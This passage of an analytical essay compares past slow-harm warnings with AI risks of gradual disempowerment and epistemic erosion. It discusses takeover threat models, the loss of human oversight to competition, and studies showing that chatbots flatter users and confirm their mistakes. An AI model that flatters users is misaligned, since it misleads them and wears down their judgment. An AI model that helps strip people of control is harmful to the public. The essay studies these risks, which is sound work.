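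*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that a risk could meet the study's criteria for being "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil counted as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Cox thought such criteria might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

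Some of the 2013 verdicts are open to the same complaint. Hansen and Tickner count monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators generally regard as safe, as a real risk. They also reject the claim that Americans overreacted to nuclear power, partly on the grounds that reactors were expensive. High costs may explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but they don't show whether the public exaggerated the danger of accidents.

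Whether the MMR vaccine scare counts as a false alarm depends on the definition. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so the scare falls outside a study of regulation. But large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, and the scare caused vaccination rates in Britain to fall. A study of how often warnings are true should count it as a false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their study shows that many supposed false alarms were about real dangers, but it can't show how often warnings in general prove false.

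### Warnings judged a generation later

A better method starts with a list of warnings that someone drew up without knowing how they would turn out. Allan Mazur, a professor of public affairs at Syracuse University, used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed in 1977. With a generation of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book.

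That is 58%, far from both "nearly always right" and "nearly always wrong". Even if the 31 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. They weren't random, because a warning that scientists quietly refuted would never have become a public controversy and so would not have been included.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings at the time. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not appear amid news of other threats. The amount of hype made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT fails both tests, because she wrote as a citizen and shortly after well-publicized alarms over cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Warnings about AI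 and thinking would get a mixed score, since many come from academic researchers but all appear amid other alarming news about AI.

Some warnings may never be proved right or wrong. Mazur (2000), in *Looking Back*, gives the example of diagnostic X-rays, which in 1990 exposed the average American to an estimated 0.04 rem of radiation a year. That exposure would eventually kill about 600,000 of the 270 million Americans then alive if cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, but nobody if doses below about 1 rem are harmless. Researchers would need an enormous study to find out which is true.

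Authorities nevertheless agreed that unneeded X-rays were unjustified. In the 1940s American shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted, and giving these machines up meant losing almost nothing.

### How alarms end

Research did settle the question of saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977, after studies found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Saccharin became one of the most heavily tested substances in the food supply, and most scientists came to accept that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats does not operate in humans. Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner think the label was reasonable at the time, since nobody could have known that the rat results would prove irrelevant to humans.

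Fears about media have mostly ended as false alarms. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared their habit to that of "a chronic alcoholic". *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) discusses this fear alongside similar ones about novels, comic books, television, video games and social media.

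In Orben's account, a new technology spreads quickly among the young, and people link it to a problem of the time, such as delinquency or depression. Politicians take up the concern but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether television makes children violent. Before they can agree, another technology arrives and public attention shifts to it.

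So evidence did not end these panics. The preprint *Avoiding Irrelevance* claims that early fears about widely adopted technologies have repeatedly proved exaggerated and then wrong, but Orben's history mainly shows that people stopped worrying. An American task force named violent television programmes as a major contributor to violence, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. After nearly every child had grown up with radio, no one went back to establish what it had done. A harm as large as tobacco's would probably have become apparent anyway, but a loss of two or three IQ points might not have.

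### Which cases to compare with AI

The media cases are closer in subject to AI's effects on thinking than lead is. As with earlier media, researchers are asking about attention, learning and dependence, and comparing people who chose how much to use the technology. Lead harms any child who takes in enough of it, but the effect of a radio or a chatbot depends on what it provides and how the person uses it. Orben criticizes early research on each new medium for ignoring such differences.

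But hindsight also biases the choice of media cases. People call a fear a "panic" when they no longer share it, so a list of past panics will contain few fears that came true, just as a list of famous poisons contains few false alarms. Comparing a new warning only with the panics would understate its credibility, and comparing it only with the poisons would overstate it.

Unlike most earlier media, such as novels, radio and television, which mainly filled people's leisure, an AI system can do a person's reasoning or writing for them. In that respect, writing may be a closer precedent. Some ancient Greek philosophers feared that writing would weaken memory, and people who can write things down probably do memorize less, but few regret the change. A warning can therefore correctly identify an effect but exaggerate its importance.

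The starting estimate of the probability that a new warning about AI and thinking is true should probably be below Mazur's 58%, at least if "true" means that the harm is both real and large. But it shouldn't be close to zero, because so many of the media fears were never resolved. The four products are still useful for showing how much harm waiting can do if a warning is true.

### Weighing the two errors

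An example with invented numbers shows how the share of true warnings and the losses from mistakes combine. Suppose governments receive 100 warnings of slow harms. Each restriction causes a loss of one unit, whether or not the warning is true. If the harm is real, early restriction prevents all of it. Before deciding on a warning, governments can run a short study. These studies find signs of harm for 80% of true warnings and, because of confounding or chance, for 30% of false ones.

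If 20 of the 100 warnings are true, the study supports 16 of these and 24 of the 80 false ones. The chance that a supported warning is true is therefore

16 / (16 + 24) = 40%

If 60 warnings are true, the same calculation gives 48 / (48 + 12), or 80%. This is Bayes' rule, which combines the starting share of true warnings with the new evidence. People who start from different sets of cases should therefore hold very different beliefs after seeing the same study result.

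Whether to act also depends on the size of the harm. As with tobacco, a larger harm justifies a restriction even when the harm is less likely. For each of three policies, the table adds the cost of the restrictions to the cost of any harm they fail to prevent.

| True warnings out of 100 | Cost of each harm | Restrict nothing | Restrict if the study finds harm | Restrict everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
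| 20 | 2 | **40** | 48 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | **80** | 100 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | **84** | 100 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 180 | **100** |

The policy with the lowest loss, in bold, depends on both the share of warnings that are false and the size of the harm relative to the loss from the restriction. Someone who thinks most warnings are false can still favour early action if the harm would be very large. But if the harm would be only twice the loss from the restriction, even someone who thinks most warnings are true should wait for the study.

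The economist Talbot Page proposed balancing the two errors in this way in 1978. According to the National Academies, his analysis found this clearly better than trying to avoid only one of them. The National Academies also note that real hazards vary in degree and that removing one can create another. A ban on nitrites in cured meat, for instance, could have reduced one cancer risk but led to more botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. Mazur adds that regulators who act on a false warning have less credibility when the next warning comes.

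For slow harms, the starting share matters more than the table suggests, because an early study is likely to miss damage that has not yet appeared. Suppose it finds signs of harm for 35% of true warnings and 30% of false ones. A positive result then raises the probability that a warning is true from 20% to 23%, or from 60% to 64%, so people who disagreed before the study will disagree about as much afterwards.

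Waiting for a better study also has risks. Orben cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are clear, society has usually adapted to it so thoroughly that changing it is slow and expensive. She considers a general policy of precaution too extreme because it could block useful technology. She would rather have experts recommend measures early, on incomplete evidence, while others monitor the results and correct mistakes. In a later report described by the University of Cambridge, she and a co-author warn that research on digital harms, including those from AI, moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account.

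Acting on a warning requires the least confidence when the measure is cheap and easy to reverse. For example, the saccharin label left the sweetener on sale while research continued, and Congress could remove the label without having to rebuild an industry.

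## How well the cases fit gradual disempowerment

The argument for gradual disempowerment has several separate steps, and the four products resemble some of them closely and others hardly at all.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their starting point with coffee. Most people in rich countries can buy a cup whenever they like, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it work mainly for their own pay. The economy meets coffee drinkers' demand because they have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

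Kulveit and colleagues think this need for human work may protect people more than voting or consumer choice does, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an economy or state that could do without human work.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can decide that too, displaced workers may have no more demanding work to move into. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely even before the AI is good enough.

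A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Refusal would threaten a state less if it taxed AI profits and policed its streets with machines. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves. A small example is "Sydney", the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

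Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to weaken the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone. People keep their incomes, but they now depend on a state that used to depend on them. Money can also buy influence over law and culture, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign as an example. Tobacco, one of the four products, is therefore already part of their argument, but only as evidence for this step.

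The weakest step in the argument for gradual disempowerment is probably the one from "the state needs people less" to "the state serves them less". Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work and can't be drafted, partly because pensioners vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way. A defender could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so the treatment of pensioners doesn't show what happens when hardly anyone is needed. The histories of lead and asbestos don't help settle this, because neither product made people less necessary.

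### Collapse or drift

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks of extinction or permanent ruin. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, attacks on networked household devices have grown into attacks on power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with.

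She compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons. Of the four products, CFCs are the closest match, because the ozone over Antarctica seemed unaffected for years and then thinned quickly.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that needs no triggering event. People could stay comfortable while losing their say in how society runs, and the result might look like a well-managed country in which elections no longer change much. They call this relative disempowerment. In a later stage, which they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

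Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, connects the two accounts by describing how several harms from AI could weaken a society's ability to respond to any of them, with a gradual handover of decisions to AI as one possible outcome. He also thinks a sudden AI takeover would be easier in a society that had already handed over much of its power, so the slow and sudden dangers are not mutually exclusive. Bales claims only that these futures are plausible enough to study, not that any of them is the most likely.

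### The comparison, feature by feature

| Feature | The four products | Gradual disempowerment | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain, shared cost | Producers profited while the public bore most of the damage | A firm saves on wages while everyone loses bargaining power | Close |
| No single culprit | Many users, but few makers of a known substance | Firms, voters and governments all hand over decisions | Partial |
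| Delay | Set by biology or chemistry once people are exposed | Depends on what institutions do next | Weak |
| Late signal | Harm shows up in statistics, often decades later | Incomes can rise while influence falls | Close |
| Agreed measure of harm | Deaths, IQ points, ozone | None yet | Poor |
| Benefit separable from harm | Often, with a substitute | Both come from AI doing human work | Poor |
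| Institutions able to respond | Mostly yes | Possibly not | Poor |

Gradual disempowerment seems to match the earlier cases on private gain. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps the whole saving and bears only a tiny part of the loss of human influence, the same imbalance that made lead profitable. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies the harm differently. It treats CFCs as the precedent for pollution from AI data centres, because both harm outsiders, but classes gradual loss of control as a harm that falls mainly on those involved. That is true in the sense that nearly everyone would be involved, but drivers who bought leaded gasoline were involved too, and many had children who breathed the exhaust.

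Gradual disempowerment resembles the CFC case less closely in who causes the harm. About 15 companies made CFCs, and governments could order them to stop through a treaty. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so governments could restrict them too, but those companies don't decide how far a bank, a court or a ministry relies on the models. Limiting what AI can do would slow the handover to AI everywhere, while limiting what institutions delegate would mean regulating millions of separate decisions, which is closer to the problem of climate change.

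The effects of delay may be easier to reverse with AI than with asbestos. A worker who had inhaled asbestos in 1960 carried the risk for life, whatever the government did in 1970. A company that hands its hiring to AI could take it back the following year, if it still employed people who knew how to do it. Future harm therefore can't be estimated from past AI use in the same way that it can from past asbestos exposure. Going back would become harder with time, and lock-in would set in at some point, but nobody can say when.

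### Rising wages and falling influence

An example with invented numbers shows why the signal could come late. An economy's output starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, while labour's share of it falls steadily from 60% to zero over 40 years.

| Year | Output | Labour's share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 10 | 163 | 45% | 73 |
| 20 | 265 | 30% | 80 |
| 30 | 432 | 15% | 65 |
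| 40 | 704 | 0% | 0 |

Labour income rises for about 20 years, while labour's share halves. Income then falls, but stays above its starting level until about year 31, when labour's share is 13%. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar curve, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

A voter who judged AI by wages would see no problem for two decades, but someone who watched labour's share of income, which statistical offices already publish, would see it fall within a few years. The comparable figure for lead, the level in children's blood, was hardly measured before the 1970s. However, a falling labour share could have several causes, and economists might spend years arguing about them while the fall continued.

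Influence over armed force may be harder to track than income. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems could shrink in steps too small to notice until people have already given up authority. It suggests repeated measurements, much as researchers tracked lead, but says the field still needs to formally define what to measure.

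### Where the comparison breaks down

That missing definition is the first serious difference from the chemicals. Doctors could disagree about whether lead was harming children, but they agreed that a lower IQ was a harm, whereas handing a decision to AI is often an improvement. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people, and they list how to tell useful assistance from a loss of influence as an open question. The same problem appears with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, does not count deferring to an AI as disempowering in itself.

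This also affects what a warning about disempowerment can claim. If researchers in 2040 found that AI made most corporate decisions, some people would call it disempowerment and others would call it good management, and death records could not settle the disagreement.

The benefits of AI are also harder to separate from the harm. Cars ran about as well on unleaded gasoline, and a safer refrigerant still keeps food cold. In the disempowerment scenario, AI is valuable because it can do what people do, and people lose influence for the same reason. Systems designed to help workers instead of replacing them may be a partial equivalent of unleaded fuel. But if replacing workers is cheaper, firms would still have a reason to do it, whereas DuPont came to expect a profit from leaving CFCs.

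The most commonly mentioned difference is speed, though it is uncertain. Andrew Critch, one of the researchers who used lead in food as a precedent, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 40% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040, in a way that would lead to extinction. This is one person's guess, and an unusually pessimistic one, but it shows how little time some researchers expect. By comparison, even restricting CFCs took 13 years from the first warning.

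How fast competition pushes people out depends on how large the advantage of automation is. Suppose highly automated firms start with 1% of a market, other firms grow by 5% a year, and nobody switches sides. The automated firms reach half the market after

ln(99) / ln((1 + g) / 1.05)

years, where g is their own growth rate. If they grow by 10% a year, this takes 99 years. If they grow by 30%, it takes 21 or 22. Firms can copy their rivals, so real change could be much faster, but the claim that those who resist will lose out says little about timing until someone estimates the advantage.

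### When the harm weakens the response

The most important difference is that disempowerment could damage the institutions that would have to stop it. Lead lowered children's intelligence slightly, and asbestos killed thousands of workers a year, but regulators, courts and journals went on functioning. Juries that had long sided with cigarette makers could change their minds. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the officials, judges and voters who might respond lose influence as the harm grows.

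Bales describes four ways harms from AI could reduce a society's capacity to act. Rising inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Dealing with repeated cyberattacks or weapons threats could use up money and attention, as Covid used up the spare capacity of British hospitals. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and so feel no urgency about it. Disinformation could stop the public from agreeing on what is wrong. Only the last two have clear parallels among the chemicals, and these are milder. The tobacco companies confused the public about smoking, but they didn't impair its ability to judge other questions.

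*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that allocate resources according to how noticeable problems are come to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay, and then remove it. It rejects the usual view that governments neglect slow problems because more noticeable ones distract them, and that better procedures could fix this. The mechanism is coherent, but governments neglected asbestos and lead for a long time without it. Ordinary inattention may be enough to explain most delay, in which case ordinary remedies may still help.

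AI also causes acute harm. Alongside the diffuse effects, Bales lists accidents in hospitals and power grids, cyberattacks, and help with biological weapons. He cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Such events have a clear date and identifiable victims, and he notes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms as well. The lead case gives some reason for caution, because the factory deaths of 1924 did not keep leaded fuel off the market for long. Rules written after an AI accident might prevent the next accident without slowing the gradual handover of control to AI.

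### Oil states, landowners and the flash crash

The central step in gradual disempowerment is that people become less needed. None of the four products had that effect, so politics may offer a better precedent. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of rentier states, which live mainly on revenue such as oil royalties instead of taxing their citizens' work. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can spend its revenue on keeping the elite and the army loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed educated workers to compete, so they invested in education. Kulveit and colleagues regard that investment as a substantial reason why both countries became democracies two generations later.

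Rentier states are a direct test of whether a government that needs its people less will also serve them less. They understate the AI case because even an oil monarchy needs human soldiers and clerks. But they may also overstate it, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are before the revenue arrives. Comparing many oil producers would tell us more about disempowerment than further study of asbestos.

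Kulveit and colleagues compare people who hope to keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies to English landowners, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many landowners stayed rich, so their disempowerment was relative. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools than ever for making and sharing art but little influence over the states around them. This case resembles gradual disempowerment more in its outcome than in its cause, since conquest and forced removal did much of the damage.

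Chin chooses the flash crash of 2010 as his precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had been spreading through the market for years before the crash. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's version of the scenario, which includes a triggering event, but the damage was brief and humans could still halt trading. No single precedent covers the whole scenario. The chemical cases are most useful for understanding why people notice harm late and who resists restrictions, while the oil states are relevant to whether people who lose economic value also lose political power.

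### Would people really let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, model only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than the textile workers were.

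Jedlička also doubts that the process would be uniform. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over deployment, so the three could follow quite different paths. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI might set off a "social singularity", his term for a political upheaval that redirects or stops AI development. The forecast of disempowerment would then be partly self-defeating.

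This criticism is fair about how smoothly the scenarios run, but less fair if it suggests that they ignore resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. Their answers, which are also guesses, are that companies could buy influence, AI surveillance could stop protests early, and a country that held back might fall behind one that didn't.

The historical examples also support Jedlička only in part. The machine-breakers resisted, but he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. All four products met resistance through lawsuits, taxes, bans and a treaty, so a model without any corrective feedback would not fit any of the four histories. For three of the products, though, the resistance came after decades of continuing harm.

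Screenwriters who strike have leverage because studios need their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that leverage shrinks as AI improves, so resistance would work best early, when the harm is hardest to demonstrate. Voters and consumers might keep their power longer than workers. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that societies' past success in correcting course does not guarantee they will succeed again.

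### Slow diffusion as a safeguard

Other critics accept that AI will change a great deal but expect the change to be slow enough to manage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will unfold over decades. The two computer scientists distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products, and spreading those products through society. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting the tool.

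Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model can pass the bar exam and still be too unreliable for a lawyer's daily work. Factories had to reorganize before they benefited from electric power. Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. But early adoption figures can go out of date quickly, and one profession's survival doesn't show that most will survive.

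If Narayanan is right about speed, governments have more time than Critch expects. But the history of lead shows that time alone offers little protection if the industry controls the research. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow diffusion doesn't make AI normal, because effects can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, so evidence of slow adoption counts against it only if the adoption also stops short of replacing people.

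Narayanan also answers this, and his answer is the more important part of his case. He predicts that most human work will shift towards specifying what AI should do and controlling it, much as the industrial revolution replaced most earlier kinds of work. People would then remain necessary, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument would fail at its third step, where systems stop relying on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for close supervision, and that firms that insist on it will lose to firms that don't.

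The two sides recommend some of the same things. Narayanan wants to protect a free press and fair labour markets, and to invest in training. Kulveit and colleagues want stronger democratic processes and human oversight of critical decisions, though they regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps that companies will try to evade. Narayanan is more worried that measures against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which could leave ordinary people with less influence.

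New AI models will not settle the disagreement by themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with a single model, GPT-5, had drawn people to their view. Better evidence would come from jobs supervising AI, which they expect to multiply. If supervisors often overrule the AI and their employers don't lose business as a result, human control is surviving competition. If supervisors approve nearly everything because checking takes too long, they may keep their jobs and salaries but no longer really make the decisions.

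## How well the cases fit epistemic erosion

Gradual disempowerment is mostly a forecast, but researchers can already test how chatbots affect what people believe and how well they think. The results are mixed, and the lasting effects found so far are small.

AI could erode knowledge by flattering people and confirming their mistakes, by taking over reasoning they need to practise, or by narrowing and polluting shared knowledge. Evidence for one of these routes is only weak evidence for the others. Lead is the natural comparison for all three, because it slightly impaired the thinking of a great many people.

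### Flattery and false confirmation

Chatbots tend to agree with users and praise them more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be agreed with.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In a set of posts about personal disputes where users of an online forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more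 in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

These effects are fairly large for one conversation, but the researchers measured intentions straight afterwards, not whether anyone apologized. Everyone in the live experiment also used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. They might have talked to a loyal friend instead, who might also have taken their side.

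*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In the experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence that followed the rule. The rule was "three even numbers", but most people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

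Suppose a player thinks these two rules are equally likely, and all the numbers are between 1 and 20. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, but only 8 that go up by two. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12, the player's odds for the narrow rule become

(1/8) / (1/1,000) = 125 to 1

so the player's confidence in a wrong answer jumps from 50% to over 99%. That would be correct if the chatbot had picked the sequence at random from those that fit the true rule. But if it picked 8-10-12 because the player had suggested the narrow rule, the example is no evidence at all. A random sequence of even numbers would have refuted the narrow rule more than 99% of the time.

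Only 5.9% of the people who used an ordinary version of ChatGPT's model found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences. More people dropped out of the random group, but its success rate would still be about 25% if every dropout were counted as a failure. However, the game was designed so that relying on confirming examples would lower players' chances, and it took only about five minutes. In many real problems, a chatbot can also supply facts that the user didn't have.

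That may be why Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found nearly the opposite. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers to questions with a correct solution more accurate, by 0.12.

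When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank, and choices were about as polarized as without AI. So flattery did push people towards their first instincts, but the information in the ordinary chatbot's advice outweighed it. They also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to polarize choices, which is a reason for caution about relying on expert intuition for this kind of harm.

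The evidence on politics is also less alarming than it first appears. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, and attitudes shifted only when people used models that researchers had made especially agreeable or disagreeable.

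A single conversation can't reveal a slow harm. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the best longer study. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. But they were no less humble about their own opinions, did not rate themselves higher relative to the average person, and spent as much time with others.

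Friends and relatives are often the people who point out that someone is wrong. If a chatbot makes them seem less rewarding to talk to, a user may lose that correction even though the chatbot has not directly changed any of the user's beliefs.

Warning people that a chatbot might be sycophantic might help somewhat. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who knew this fell into extreme false beliefs much less often, though still more often than with a chatbot that made random errors. Labelling advice as AI-generated is probably not enough. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and sycophancy affected both groups about equally.

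### Less practice in reasoning

Even a chatbot that never flatters or makes mistakes could leave people worse at thinking if they stop doing the work they would have learned from. Experiments in schools and universities suggest that whether this happens depends mainly on the chatbot's design.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better marks on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse marks on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, got 127% better practice marks than students without a chatbot and about the same exam marks.

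Good design can also improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students some material in class and some with an AI tutor they had built for the course. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor as in class, and in less time. Both studies tested students soon after they had practised, so neither shows what happens over years of schooling.

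Sycophancy can also interfere with learning. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one as helpers for novices on problem-solving tasks, and the less sycophantic one corrected more of the novices' mistaken beliefs.

The Turkish result is the closest match in this research to lead's effect on children, because a student who never learns a skill has no earlier performance to compare against. Experts who lose a skill, as doctors who rely on AI may do, have a record of past performance. The students' practice marks would also have misled a school that watched only homework. It would have seen a large improvement and discovered the loss only by taking the chatbot away for an exam.

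### A narrower stock of shared knowledge

Writers on AI often describe its effect on public knowledge as pollution. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* collects examples, including the linguist Emily Bender's comparison of AI text to an oil spill. It also quotes Rich Felker, who compares AI to the fossil fuel industry because it burns through written knowledge much faster than people can replace it. This depletion is a different problem from pollution, because public knowledge can decline when people stop writing good material, even if no bad material is added.

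There is some evidence of depletion. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Each programmer may have received an equally good answer from the chatbot, but nobody else could find it with a search. The fall shows that programmers share less in public, but not that they know less.

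AI can also make people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) reports an experiment in which some writers of very short stories could get ideas from an AI model. Readers rated these writers' stories as better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without AI ideas.

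The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured can be read in a similar way. On questions with a correct answer, convergence was associated with greater accuracy. Questions of taste or morality can't be checked against a correct answer, and a society in which hundreds of millions of people consult a few similar models might lose some useful disagreement about them.

A more extreme possibility is that AI models learn from the output of earlier models until rare facts and views disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the simplest case, each generation draws n examples from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them and passes that on. The expected variance after g generations is

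original variance × (1 − 1/n)^g

With 100 examples per generation, only 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, and the extremes disappear first. But in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models don't collapse this way if developers keep the original human data and add the new text to it, which is closer to what developers do in practice.

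This work concerns AI models rather than people. The economic models do cover people, and they describe how accurate AI advice could erode a community's general knowledge, but nobody has yet shown that their conditions hold in a real society. So the evidence is weakest for the route to epistemic erosion that would affect society most broadly.

### Heavy users and people who stop

The trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how hard it is to measure the effect of ordinary use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how long to talk beyond the five minutes.

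Heavier use was linked to more loneliness and dependence, even after adjustment for participants' starting levels, and heavier users also socialized less. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, this is the same kind of evidence as a comparison between heavy and light smokers, with a much weaker association. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole sample, which Fang and colleagues concede could be due to the holidays or the season. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, and one of the researchers described the project as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find" (The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

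A smaller trial did include a comparison group. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But each group had fewer than 100 people, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

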